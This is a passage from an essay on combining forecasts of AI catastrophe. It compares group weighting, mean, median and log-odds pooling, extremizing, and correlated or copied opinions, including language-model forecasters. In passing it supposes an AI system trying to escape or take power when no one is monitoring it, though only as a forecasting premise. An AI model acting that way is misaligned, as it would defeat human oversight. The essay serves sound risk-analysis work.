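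Success in forecasting contests gives much less reason to trust AIRO's forecasts of AI catastrophe. AIRO asks general-purpose models, which Astral Codex Ten puts about six months behind the specialised systems that win contests. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, just as people have. When the institute tested an earlier generation of models, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and AIRO's estimate of how much the risk would rise if progress were faster is a conditional forecast.

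Language models may still be worth including in a pool of forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the prediction-market consensus, yet combining the two gave better forecasts than the markets alone. A less accurate source can improve a pool if it adds different information or makes different mistakes. But adding weak sources indiscriminately does harm. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did.

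### Choosing the weights

Without track records on forecasting catastrophe, giving each group equal weight is a good default. Superforecasters and experts did not differ significantly in overall accuracy in the XPT. There is evidence that one group was better at forecasting AI progress, but that is little reason to expect it to be better at forecasting the later steps to a catastrophe. If we pooled AI Impacts' 1,580 researchers with the XPT's 89 superforecasters and weighted each person equally, the researchers would get 95% of the weight merely because they are easier to recruit. For the same reason, a specialist who has published a detailed model should count as one member of a group of specialists, however persuasive the model is, unless there is evidence that their judgement is unusually good.

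Another defensible scheme uses different weights for different parts of the question. One can judge how fast AI will improve by favouring trend extrapolation and the groups that have recently been most accurate, but keep the weights equal when judging how dangerous a given speed of progress would be. If someone then gives rapid progress a 70% chance and slow progress 30%, LEAP's conditional forecasts of 10% and 2% imply a 7.6% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, compared with the 5% the experts gave directly.

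Someone who thinks accuracy on AI progress should count for more can also tilt the weights on catastrophe, but not by much. The 3-to-1 ratio from the XPT's four AI results is a reasonable limit for favoring experts over superforecasters. Someone who distrusts the experts because of their interest in the technology, or the specialists because of how they came to the field, might reverse the ratio. In a simple weighted average of the XPT's median extinction forecasts, putting three-quarters of the weight on the experts gives 2.3%, equal weights give 1.7%, and putting three-quarters on the superforecasters gives 1.0%. It is best to fix the weights before looking at what each group said, because the choice changes the answer by more than a factor of two and it is very easy to find good reasons for trusting the people one already agrees with.

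## Combining many forecasts into one probability

Averaging the probabilities of the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters, with equal weight on each group, gives a 1.7% chance of extinction. Averaging their log-odds gives 1.1%. The difference comes entirely from the pooling rule, and it gets much larger when forecasters are further apart. Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* notes that researchers agree that pooled forecasts usually beat individual ones but have reached no consensus on how to pool them.

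Suppose, for illustration, that five people give AI existential catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their mean is 23.2%. It may seem odd that blending such different opinions could help, but for squared error there is a simple proof that it does. Write x for a member's forecast, m for the mean of the forecasts, and y for the outcome (1 if the catastrophe happens, 0 if it doesn't). A member's error, x−y, equals (x−m) + (m−y). When we square this and average over the members, the cross term disappears, because the members' distances above and below their own mean cancel. What remains is

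(m−y)² = average of (x−y)² − average of (x−m)².

The mean forecast's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts. The spread can't be negative, so the mean never has a larger squared error than the members do on average. In this panel the spread is 0.117, so the mean's Brier score is lower than the members' average by that amount whether or not a catastrophe happens. The mean scores 0.054 against an average of 0.171 if no catastrophe happens, and 0.590 against 0.706 if one does.

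This guarantee is modest because it only compares the group's score with the score someone would expect from trusting a member picked at random. A good member can still beat the group. If no catastrophe happens, four of these five people will have scored better than the mean of their forecasts. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that members share, like the XPT's low forecasts of AI progress.

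### Three rules applied to one panel

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The median is the middle forecast, or the average of the middle two if the number of forecasts is even. To compute the log-odds pool, we convert each probability to log-odds, take the weighted mean, and convert the result back to a probability. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds.

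The five log-odds are −6.91, −4.60, −2.94, −1.39 and 2.20. They average −2.73, which corresponds to odds of 0.065 to 1, or a probability of 6.1%. The table shows this result beside those from the other two rules, and how all three results change when the panel changes.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Log-odds pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five forecasters | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Without the 90% forecaster | 6.5% | 3% | 1.9% |
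| Without the 0.1% forecaster | 29.0% | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| 0.1% replaced by one in a million | 23.2% | 5% | 1.6% |

The person at 90% contributes 18 of the mean's 23.2 percentage points, so the mean falls by almost three-quarters when that person leaves. The log-odds pool falls by a similar proportion, because 90% is also far above the other forecasts on the log-odds scale. The median falls only because the middle of the panel is now halfway between 1% and 5%, and it would have fallen just as far if that person had said 21%.

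The lowest forecast on the panel affects the log-odds pool much more than the mean. If the most optimistic member says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the mean doesn't visibly change, but the log-odds pool falls from 6.1% to 1.6%. So people who worry that one alarmed forecaster can dominate a mean should also worry that one very confident optimist can dominate a log-odds pool.

A single extreme forecast can largely determine a log-odds pool. Carlsmith and the four reviewers whose figures appeared beside his gave overall estimates of 5%, 0.00002%, 0.4%, 30% and 65%. Their mean is 20%, their median is 5% and their log-odds pool is 0.8%. Without the 0.00002%, which came from the reviewer Thorstad, the pool would be 10%. If Thorstad had instead said 0.1%, perhaps after allowing for a flaw in his argument, it would be 4.2%. Before pooling forecasts this way, it is therefore important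 to check whether each one is an all-things-considered estimate or was reached only by multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises.

A forecast of exactly 0% has log-odds of negative infinity, so a single one makes the log-odds pool 0%. Surveys on AI risk do contain zeros, as AI Impacts' 2023 survey did, so the analyst has to replace them with a small positive probability. If one respondent in ten answers 0%, replacing the zeros with 0.01% instead of 0.1% lowers the pooled odds by about a fifth.

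### When the mean is the right answer

The strongest justification for the linear pool is the law of total probability, which forecasters can also use to allow for a model being wrong. If exactly one of several models is right and we don't know which, the probability of catastrophe is a linear pool of their probabilities, each weighted by the chance that its model is right. For example, if a fair coin flip decides whether we toss a coin that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time, the chance of heads on that toss is 50%. The same reasoning works for any two probabilities, including 0.1% and 90%.

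Under this interpretation, averaging our panel's forecasts to get 23.2% gives the 90% forecaster a one-in-five chance of having the right model. Someone who puts that chance at 5% and splits the rest equally among the other four should get 10.7%. Even if the 90% forecaster had no chance of being right, the result would be 6.5%, the mean of the other four, which is still above the 6.1% that the log-odds pool gives for all five. So the log-odds pool's answer must be too low if one of the five has the right model and the four lower forecasts are equally plausible.

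Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, makes a similar point with a choice between two options. One is certainly worth 10. The other is a gamble on a prize worth 500, and one expert puts the chance of winning at 10% while another puts it at 0.1%. The mean of the probabilities is about 5%, so the gamble is worth about 25 and we should take it. The log-odds pool is about 1%, which makes the gamble worth only about 5. Now suppose the second expert lowers their estimate to one in a billion. The mean hardly changes, but the log-odds pool falls so far that we should refuse the gamble even for a prize of 500,000. That seems wrong when one of the two experts thinks there is a 10% chance of winning it.

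Ord also shows that the mean can mislead if we average the wrong quantity. Suppose one expert gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year and another gives it 0.1%. Averaging these gives 5.05% a year, or an expected life of about 20 years. But the experts' figures imply expected lives of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. The institution will probably fail early if the first expert is right, so if it survives for decades, the second is probably right. An average annual rate doesn't account for this. We can make the same mistake with AI forecasts for different dates, so it is better to convert each forecast to a probability by the date that matters, such as 2100, before pooling them.

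Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* gives a less obvious argument for the mean. In its example, two people watch different tosses of the same coin and then predict the next toss. Suppose one sees 10 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in another 100. Their forecasts for heads will be about 10% and 30%, and anyone who had seen all 200 tosses would say about 20%, which is the mean. Pooling the log-odds would give 17.9%. So if forecasters base their numbers mainly on frequencies in separate, equally large sets of past cases, the mean combines their evidence almost perfectly.

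### The case for averaging log-odds

Suppose an insider and an outsider forecast the same event. The outsider knows little and says 10%. The insider first says 0.1%, then lowers it to 0.01% after learning more. The mean of the two forecasts barely changes, from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the log-odds pool falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. If extreme forecasts usually come from people with strong evidence, a rule that responds to such forecasts will do better.

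The log-odds pool is also "externally Bayesian". As *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) explains, this means that updating everyone's probabilities on shared evidence and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating the pool. The property holds because the evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, and therefore to their average.

The mean fails the test, sometimes by a wide margin. Suppose our five forecasters see a serious AI incident, and all agree that such an incident is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. If they pool first, the mean of 23.2% rises to 47.6%. If they update first, their forecasts become 0.3%, 2.9%, 13.6%, 42.9% and 96.4%, with a mean of 31.2%. The log-odds pool is 16.4% in either order. With an odd number of forecasters, the median also passes the test.

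A defender of the mean can reply that the discrepancy comes from keeping the weights equal. The incident was less surprising to the 90% forecaster than to the 0.1% forecaster, so it is evidence about which of them has the right model. If we also update the weights by Bayes' theorem, the 90% forecaster's weight rises from 20% to 38%, and the linear pool of the updated forecasts is 47.6%, the same figure we got by pooling first. This is a good reply if the weights are chances of being right. A log-odds pool with fixed weights gives the same answer whether we update on shared evidence before or after pooling, but it doesn't give more weight to forecasters whose predictions were better. However, people who use the mean rarely update the weights, and if they don't, the order of pooling and updating can change their answer by 16 percentage points.

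Baccelli and Stewart give another argument for geometric pooling, which is the same as log-odds pooling for a yes-or-no question. Suppose people start with the same prior, each learns something true, and each then reports a probability for every possible state of the world. Geometric pooling then gives the probabilities that someone with everyone's evidence would have, while linear pooling does so only in trivial cases. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, a coin is tossed twice, and one person learns that the first toss is heads while another learns that the second is tails. Together they know that the sequence is heads then tails. The geometric pool gives that sequence 100%, because it gives zero to any sequence that either person has ruled out. The linear pool gives it only a third.

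Pettigrew and Weisberg are not persuaded that this favours geometric pooling. Other rules, including one based on harmonic means, give the same perfect result under the same assumptions. And a colleague who gives you their probability for every possible sequence has usually revealed what they saw, so it would be easier to ask them directly. That objection seems decisive for forecasts of AI risk, because forecasters give one number for one event, they started with different priors, and nobody has strictly ruled anything out.

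The choice of rule also depends on the choice of score. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* shows that the rule with the largest guaranteed improvement over picking a forecaster at random is the mean for the Brier score and the log-odds pool for the log score. In our panel, the log-odds pool's log score is 0.45 better than the average member's whether or not a catastrophe happens. But if one happens, its Brier score is 0.88, worse than the average member's 0.71, so the mean's guarantee for the Brier score doesn't apply to the log-odds pool. It doesn't apply to the median either. Someone who thinks the difference between 0.01% and 1% is important has a reason to prefer both the log score and the log-odds pool.

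### The median and calibration

The median is useful mainly because no single respondent can move it far, whether by typing 90 instead of 9 or by answering as a joke. This matters in a survey of thousands of strangers, where checking each answer is impossible. But the median doesn't reflect how far away the other forecasts are. If our 20% forecaster moved to 90%, two-fifths of the panel would expect a catastrophe, yet the median would still be 5%. A compromise is to trim the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, a method reviewed in *Forecast combinations* (2022). This gives our panel a mean of 8.7%.

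Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, as long as each has some weight. Take Ana, who forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning, and add a perfect forecaster who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. Both are calibrated if it rains on 30% of days. Their mean is 65% before wet days and 15% before dry days, but it rains on all of the 65% days and none of the 15% days. The mean isn't extreme enough because it gives weight to Ana's forecast, which doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

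Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three equally good forecasters, in which the linear pool's variance averages about 4.2 but the squared error of its central forecast averages only 2.8. A pooled forecast of the year a technology will arrive could be too spread out for the same reason.

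This theorem is a weaker argument for averaging log-odds than it might appear. The log-odds pool isn't calibrated in general either. If two people have separate evidence and both say 80%, both rules return 80%, though their combined evidence may support a higher probability. The theorem also assumes that the panel's members are calibrated, which is hard to believe when they have read the same arguments and concluded 0.1% and 90%. If some of them are overconfident, the mean's tendency to give less extreme probabilities may be an advantage.

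### What happened on questions with known answers

The best-known test is in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The researchers' own rule did best. It takes the log-odds pool and moves it further from 50% by an amount fitted to the data. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, this rule had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and some more complicated rules, even though the forecasts didn't follow the statistical distribution that the method assumes. The plain log-odds pool also beat the mean and the median, but lost to some of the more complicated rules.

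In a larger test, Simon M, a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, compared the rules on 847 of the site's yes-or-no questions with known answers. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. He scored each rule twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on people who had updated recently. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts favoured | Log, recent forecasts favoured |
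| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds pool | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The log-odds pool scored best of the three every time, and the order was the same in a later run on 856 questions that also favoured recent forecasts. But the choice of weights mattered more than the rule. Favouring recent forecasts improved the mean's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching from the mean to the log-odds pool did. The mean weighted towards recent forecasts easily beat the log-odds pool with equal weights.

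Another rule, the geometric mean of the probabilities, did slightly better than the log-odds pool, with a Brier score of 0.114 when recent forecasts counted for more. It isn't a sensible general rule, because its probabilities don't add up to 100%. For forecasts of 1% and 30%, it gives the event a 5.5% chance of happening and an 83.2% chance of not happening, a total of 88.7%. It did well because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that interesting things would happen, and this rule lowers every estimate. When someone repeated the test later, its advantage had disappeared. The log-odds pool may also have benefited from a bias in the forecasts. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. The log-odds pool usually gives a more extreme answer than the arithmetic mean, so it should do well with an underconfident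 crowd whether or not it combines information better.

These results are a good reason to use the log-odds pool for ordinary forecasting questions, but they may not settle which rule to use for a panel split between 0.1% and 90%. Two of Satopää's co-authors, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, ran the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in a tournament for US intelligence agencies. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the tournament's organisers chose questions that could reasonably be given a probability between 10% and 90%, and that most of the events were less than a year away. When forecasts stay in that range, the mean and the log-odds pool typically differ by no more than three percentage points. In a 1978 experiment, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions and found little difference between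 the two methods, but the individual probabilities stayed between 5% and 95%. The script for the Metaculus test used only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so the test couldn't show how to treat a forecast of 0.1%.

The log-odds pool gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence. That is right for a question about next month's election, where someone who says 0.1% when everyone else says 30% has probably seen something the others haven't. On AI catastrophe, however, the people at both extremes are confident in arguments that the other side has already heard, and nobody has checked whether that kind of confidence deserves the same influence.

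About 20 to 30 resolved questions with panels like ours would be enough to favour 23.2% over 6.1%, or the reverse, by around 20 to 1. It is hard to find questions that resolve soon and on which informed people disagree this much, and any we found would be about subjects other than AI existential risk.

### Does a skewed distribution "dissolve" the risk?

The choice of rule had a large effect on one widely discussed estimate of AI risk. Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a contest in which the Future Fund, a foundation, asked whether its own estimates of AI risk were wrong. Bates concluded that the best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%.

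Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He asked for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises that had no 2070 deadline and excluded catastrophes that someone deliberately uses AI to cause. He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each forecast, he picked a respondent at random for each premise, took that person's answer, and multiplied the answers together. One low answer makes the product low however high the others are, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The results were therefore very skewed, with just over half below 3% and about 5% of them at 50% or more. Their log-odds pool was 1.6%, but their mean was 9.6%.

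Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. That can be true even if the overall probability of catastrophe is 9.6%. If each of the 5,000 results is a way the world might be, the situation is like the coin chosen by another coin, and the chance of catastrophe is the mean. A reader of the essay gave a similar example. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, and both are equally likely. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average and should be taken. The log-odds pool is 9%, which would make the bet look like a loss of about $11. Someone who took many such bets would win about 25% of them. Decisions based on expected value, such as how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, should therefore use the mean of the distribution rather than the 1.6%, which describes a typical result and leaves out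 most of the danger.

A separate objection is that Bates mixed answers from different people. If Aida gives 10% for each of six premises and Bjorn gives 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If we instead build artificial forecasters by choosing each answer at random from Aida or Bjorn, the mean falls to 2.6%, because almost all of them get at least one 10% from Aida. But Aida and Bjorn probably differ on every premise for the same reason, such as how hard they think AI is to control, so a world in which Bjorn is right about half the premises is less likely than the mixing implies. When Bates checked the effect by keeping each respondent's answers together, the log-odds pool rose to 2.3% and the mean to 17.3%, so mixing had removed nearly half of the mean risk.

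Bates accepted that he had no firm principle for preferring the log-odds pool and said that his main point was about the distribution. The distribution matters because, if the risk is either very low or very high, research that reveals which it is could be extremely valuable. His survey suggested that the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI system that tried to take power. However, many distributions can produce the same overall risk. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. The distribution should change a decision only if someone can find out which case is real, or if the available measures would work better in one case than in another.

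### Reporting more than one rule

For most panels, the choice of rule matters little. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez, for example, collected forecasts of 0.39%, 0.40%, 1.40% and 2.21% for the annual risk of nuclear war. Their mean is 1.1% and their log-odds pool is 0.8%, and few decisions would depend on the difference. For AI catastrophe, the two can differ by a factor of four, so anyone who publishes a pooled forecast should give the mean, the median and the log-odds pool, along with the individual forecasts or at least their range. If a survey publishes only a median, readers can't calculate the other two figures.

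If a decision needs a single number, the method of combining forecasts should depend on what the forecasts are and what the number is for. The mean suits forecasts from rival models when one of the models is roughly right, and it suits decisions about how much to spend. The log-odds pool suits considered forecasts by people who each have part of the evidence, after any zeros and figures that leave out model error have been dealt with. The median is safest when some of the answers may be careless. The mean suits a panel on AI catastrophe better than it suits most panels, because much of the disagreement is about which picture of AI is correct. For a decision about spending, the mean of 23% is therefore a more defensible summary of our five forecasts than 6%, but only if the person using it would give the forecaster who said 90% a one-in-five chance of being right.

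## Correcting for shared information and copied opinions

The mean, median and log-odds pool of five forecasts are the same whether the forecasters did separate research or all read the same report. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) uses a fair coin and a two-headed coin to show why this is a problem. Someone picks one of the coins at random, flips it and gets heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair one to land heads, so anyone who sees the flip should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. Suppose two people both say 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin, it has landed heads twice and the right answer is 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can give the right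 answer in both.

A plain average of forecasts is not extreme enough when the forecasters have separate evidence. If they rely on the same sources, or on one another, their agreement makes the average look better supported than it is. Both problems may affect a group that forecasts AI catastrophe, and making its average more extreme will worsen the forecast if the members agree mainly because they copied one another.

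### Multiplying the odds

Suppose two people start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and both arrive at 70%. Each has moved from even odds to 7 to 3, so each one's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the even odds by 7/3 twice, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. The mean, the median and the log-odds pool would all give 70%.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, recommend this multiplication as a shortcut for people who learn each other's probabilities. If one person says p and the other says q, both should move to

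pq / (pq + (1−p)(1−q)).

In one of their examples, a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out separately, and the colleague is 96% sure. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, which seems wrong, because the colleague has confirmed the answer. Multiplying the odds raises it above 99.8%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) defends the same rule, arguing that for opinions about an objective chance, it in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

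The rule assumes the two people's evidence is independent once we know the outcome. It also treats 50% as the point at which a forecast carries no information, so any forecast below 50% lowers the combined forecast. This makes the simple version useless for AI catastrophe. If two people both say 5%, the rule gives 0.3%, even if both had started at 0.1% and moved up to 5% after finding alarming evidence. For the illustrative panel with forecasts of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, it gives about one in 835,000, more than 800 times lower than the most optimistic member's forecast.

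Easwaran and colleagues allow for other neutral points in a more general version. If everyone started from the same prior odds, we can find each person's likelihood ratio by dividing their odds by the prior odds, and then multiply the prior odds by all the ratios. The five forecasts combine to 0.8% with a shared prior of 10%, and to 99.1% with a shared prior of 1%. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, which none of the five people reported.

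### Extremizing around a baseline

Nobody should believe either of those results, because five people who have followed the same debate don't have wholly separate evidence. Extremizing is a milder correction that moves a pooled forecast further from a chosen baseline. If L is the log-odds of the pooled forecast, b is the log-odds of the baseline and d is the extremizing factor, the new log-odds are

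b + d(L − b).

A factor of 1 leaves the pooled forecast unchanged, which is right if everyone has the same evidence. If everyone's evidence is separate, the factor should equal the number of forecasters, which gives the same result as multiplying their odds. It is hard to choose a factor in between when forecasters share only some of their evidence.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derived one for people who don't know how much the evidence overlaps. For n forecasters it is

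d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1).

This is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the group grows. The derivation assumes diminishing returns, which roughly means that each person's information adds less the more we already know. Some information doesn't behave like this. Suppose there are two random digits, each 0 or 1, and two people each see a different one. If asked whether the digits differ, each person says 50%. Together they know the answer, but no formula could recover it from two forecasts of 50%. Evidence about AI may sometimes be similar. Knowing that a system would try to escape, or that nobody is monitoring it, may mean little without the other fact.

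Given that assumption, Neyman and Roughgarden look for the factor that performs best when an adversary arranges the forecasters' evidence to make the chosen rule do as badly as possible. They measure a rule by how much it improves on the baseline, as a share of the improvement someone with everyone's evidence could achieve. With five forecasters, averaging guarantees at least 34% of that improvement and extremizing at least 41%. The factor of 1.53 is therefore a compromise between panels that need no extremizing and panels that need a lot, not an estimate of what any particular panel needs. The proof also concerns averages of quantities such as economic growth, so applying the factor to log-odds needs separate evidence.

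On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a log-odds pool that favoured recent forecasts had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing it around 50% with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor improved the score to 0.111, about as good as the score from the best constant factor in hindsight, 1.55. Changing the baseline from 50% to 36%, the share of the questions that had resolved "yes", improved the score by the same amount again, to 0.106. Forecasters couldn't have known the 36% exactly in advance, though the share had been fairly stable over time. Some of the gain may have come from correcting Metaculus users' underconfidence.

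For AI catastrophe, both the size and the direction of the correction depend on the baseline. The table shows the results of applying factors of 1.5 and 5 to the five-person panel's log-odds pool of 6.1%.

| Baseline | Factor 1 (same evidence) | Factor 1.5 | Factor 5 (separate evidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 6.1% | 14.3% | 99.1% |

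If the forecasters started at 50%, their evidence has on balance lowered their estimates, and combining it should lower the estimate further. Combining it should have the opposite effect if they started at 1%, because their evidence has then raised their estimates. The baseline should be the probability they would have given before seeing any of this evidence. On Metaculus, the record of past questions is a reasonable substitute, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. Estimates based on counting past technologies ranged from 0.1% to 4.5%, and comparing AI with a new intelligent species suggests a much higher starting point. The five forecasters probably started from different baselines, too.

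People have also suggested using the previous forecast on the same question as the baseline. With AI Impacts' 2023 median of 5% as the baseline, extremizing its 2024 median of 10% by a factor of 1.5 would give about 14%. But much of that doubling came from people choosing round numbers, and extremizing would exaggerate it. Another suggestion is to use the forecasts of well-calibrated people who know little about the subject. With the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% as the baseline, the same factor would raise the AI experts' 3% to about 8%. But the superforecasters had spent months on the question. The calculation also assumes that the experts are more worried because they know more. If they are more worried because worried people tend to enter the field, extremizing increases the bias.

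It seems better not to extremize pooled forecasts of AI catastrophe. Extremizing corrects for evidence that forecasters haven't shared, and most people in this dispute have read the same arguments but weigh them differently. Some do have unshared evidence, such as researchers who have tested unreleased systems. Anyone who extremizes a panel of such people's forecasts should still publish the baseline, the extremizing factor and the original pooled forecast.

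### How many separate opinions a panel contains

A large panel can contain surprisingly few separate opinions. Suppose that each forecaster's error has the same variance v, and that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r. The error of the mean of n forecasts then has variance v(1+(n−1)r)/n. If the errors were independent, the mean of m forecasts would have an error variance of v/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

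m = n / (1 + (n−1)r).

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 people are worth about three independent ones. The number can never exceed 1/r, however many people join.

| People asked | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The last row uses the size of AI Impacts' fourth survey. If researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, we learn almost nothing more about the risk by asking 1,580 of them instead of 100. A larger survey mainly helps us measure more precisely what the group believes, although news reports often cite a survey's size as a reason to believe its answer.

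The effective number of forecasters also equals the correct extremizing factor around their prior, provided that they are calibrated, start from the same prior, and each receive an equally informative signal with normally distributed noise. Under this model, a factor of 1.5 for five people corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. On Metaculus, where half of the questions in an earlier test had at least 78 forecasters, the best factor of 1.55 would imply a correlation of about 0.64. Real forecasters don't fit the model exactly, but the comparison suggests that even a big crowd answering ordinary questions may have only one or two people's worth of separate evidence.

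Nobody can measure r for AI catastrophe, because that would take many catastrophes, or at least many occasions on which one might have happened. We also can't infer it from how similar the forecasts are, because strong evidence can make people agree even if they have never spoken to one another, as it does about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Both experts and superforecasters guessed too low on all four of the XPT's questions about AI performance, which is weak evidence that the correlation is substantial. The other evidence is about how people arrive at their forecasts.

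### Why forecasts of AI catastrophe share errors

Many forecasters use the same few texts. One XPT participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had taken Carlsmith's premises and put in their own probabilities. They may have thought hard about each number, but if the choice of premises makes the product too low, all their forecasts will be too low. Averaging those forecasts would correct only for unusual views on individual premises.

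Friends and colleagues influence forecasts too. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who go to the same meetings hear the same arguments and learn which estimates their friends consider sensible. The experts may still be right, but a second expert from the same circle adds less information than one who came to the subject another way.

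Organisers can create correlation by accident. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0% to 10%. A number that someone has just seen can pull their own estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and members of the public were extremely sensitive to the examples in the XPT's questions. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above the estimates of 5% and 10% because they took them to be the highest a sensible person could give.

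The list's influence is hard to judge. The experts' median of 3% is close to 5%, but the superforecasters saw the same list and ended up at 0.38%, so it can't have determined everyone's answer. The organisers could have measured the effect by showing half of the participants no earlier estimates. The prizes for predicting other people's forecasts gave participants another reason to stay near familiar numbers. The prizes thus encouraged herding, which means moving towards what others say because they say it. Herding narrows the range of forecasts without adding evidence about AI.

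Language models have even more in common than people do. Companies train them on overlapping text, which includes the surveys, essays and arguments that human forecasters have read. AIRO's four models come from only two companies, so counting them as four independent experts would greatly overstate the evidence they provide. Counting the 241 models whose median matched the AI Impacts survey as independent experts would have the same problem.

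Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested whether agreement between AI advisers is a sign of skill. Seven advisers, all versions of Google's Gemini instructed to reason in different ways, had forecast the price changes of 232 investments in each of four periods. The average error of their mean forecast was 10.31 percentage points when they agreed most closely and 21.05 when they disagreed most. Predicting no change in price would have given errors of 9.89 and 21.15 points on the same investments. The advisers' errors were smaller when they agreed because they had agreed about investments with stable prices, which are easier for anyone to forecast. Over all 928 forecasts, they did no better than the prediction of no change.

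The study covers only four overlapping periods, and Ramdowar works for the company that runs the advisers, though the result doesn't favor its product. The study is still a useful warning about AIRO. If several models all put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 below 1%, that may only show that most forecasts give low probabilities to unprecedented near-term events.

Language models can also be more certain than people about the same question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared nine cybersecurity experts' estimates of how much AI would help attackers with estimates from language models answering as simulated experts. The models expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI, and their answers implied a lower total risk. The gap in total risk grew with the difficulty of the tasks the AI was assumed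 to manage. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but simulated experts' greater certainty isn't a good reason to think that human experts are too unsure.

One practical correction is to divide the weight among sources of opinion before dividing it among people. For example, if eight people say 5% because they accept the same report, and two others have each done separate work and say 20%, counting people equally gives a mean of 8%, while counting the report once gives 15%. The second method gives the group too little weight if some of the eight checked the report's reasoning carefully, because their agreement is then partly evidence that the report is right. A fair weight for the group lies somewhere between one person's and eight people's, and forecasters can narrow it down by asking each of the eight what they would have believed without the report.

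### Counting an opinion twice

Reasonable people often change their forecasts when they learn what others think, which creates a problem for anyone who later pools those forecasts. Easwaran and colleagues describe three people whose initial probabilities, based on independent evidence, are 80%, 60% and 60%. Multiplying the odds gives 90%. If the two people at 60% talk first, they both correctly move to 69%. If the third person then wrongly treats these two new forecasts as independent, the result is 95%, because each of the original 60% forecasts is counted twice.

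Copied opinions can also distort ordinary averages. Suppose a well-known researcher puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, and nine other people would each say 2% from the arguments alone. Out of respect for the researcher, each of the nine moves halfway, to 6%. A survey of all ten then reports a mean of 6.4%, whereas the mean of their original opinions is 2.8%. Each answer gets a tenth of the weight, but the researcher's opinion gets 55% in total because it also makes up half of each of the other nine answers. If the researcher reads the survey and takes the nine answers of 6% as support for being worried, they are counting their own opinion as evidence for itself. A well-known sceptic could pull the results down in the same way. If the researcher later finds a flaw in the argument for 10%, the other nine may go on saying 6% for years.

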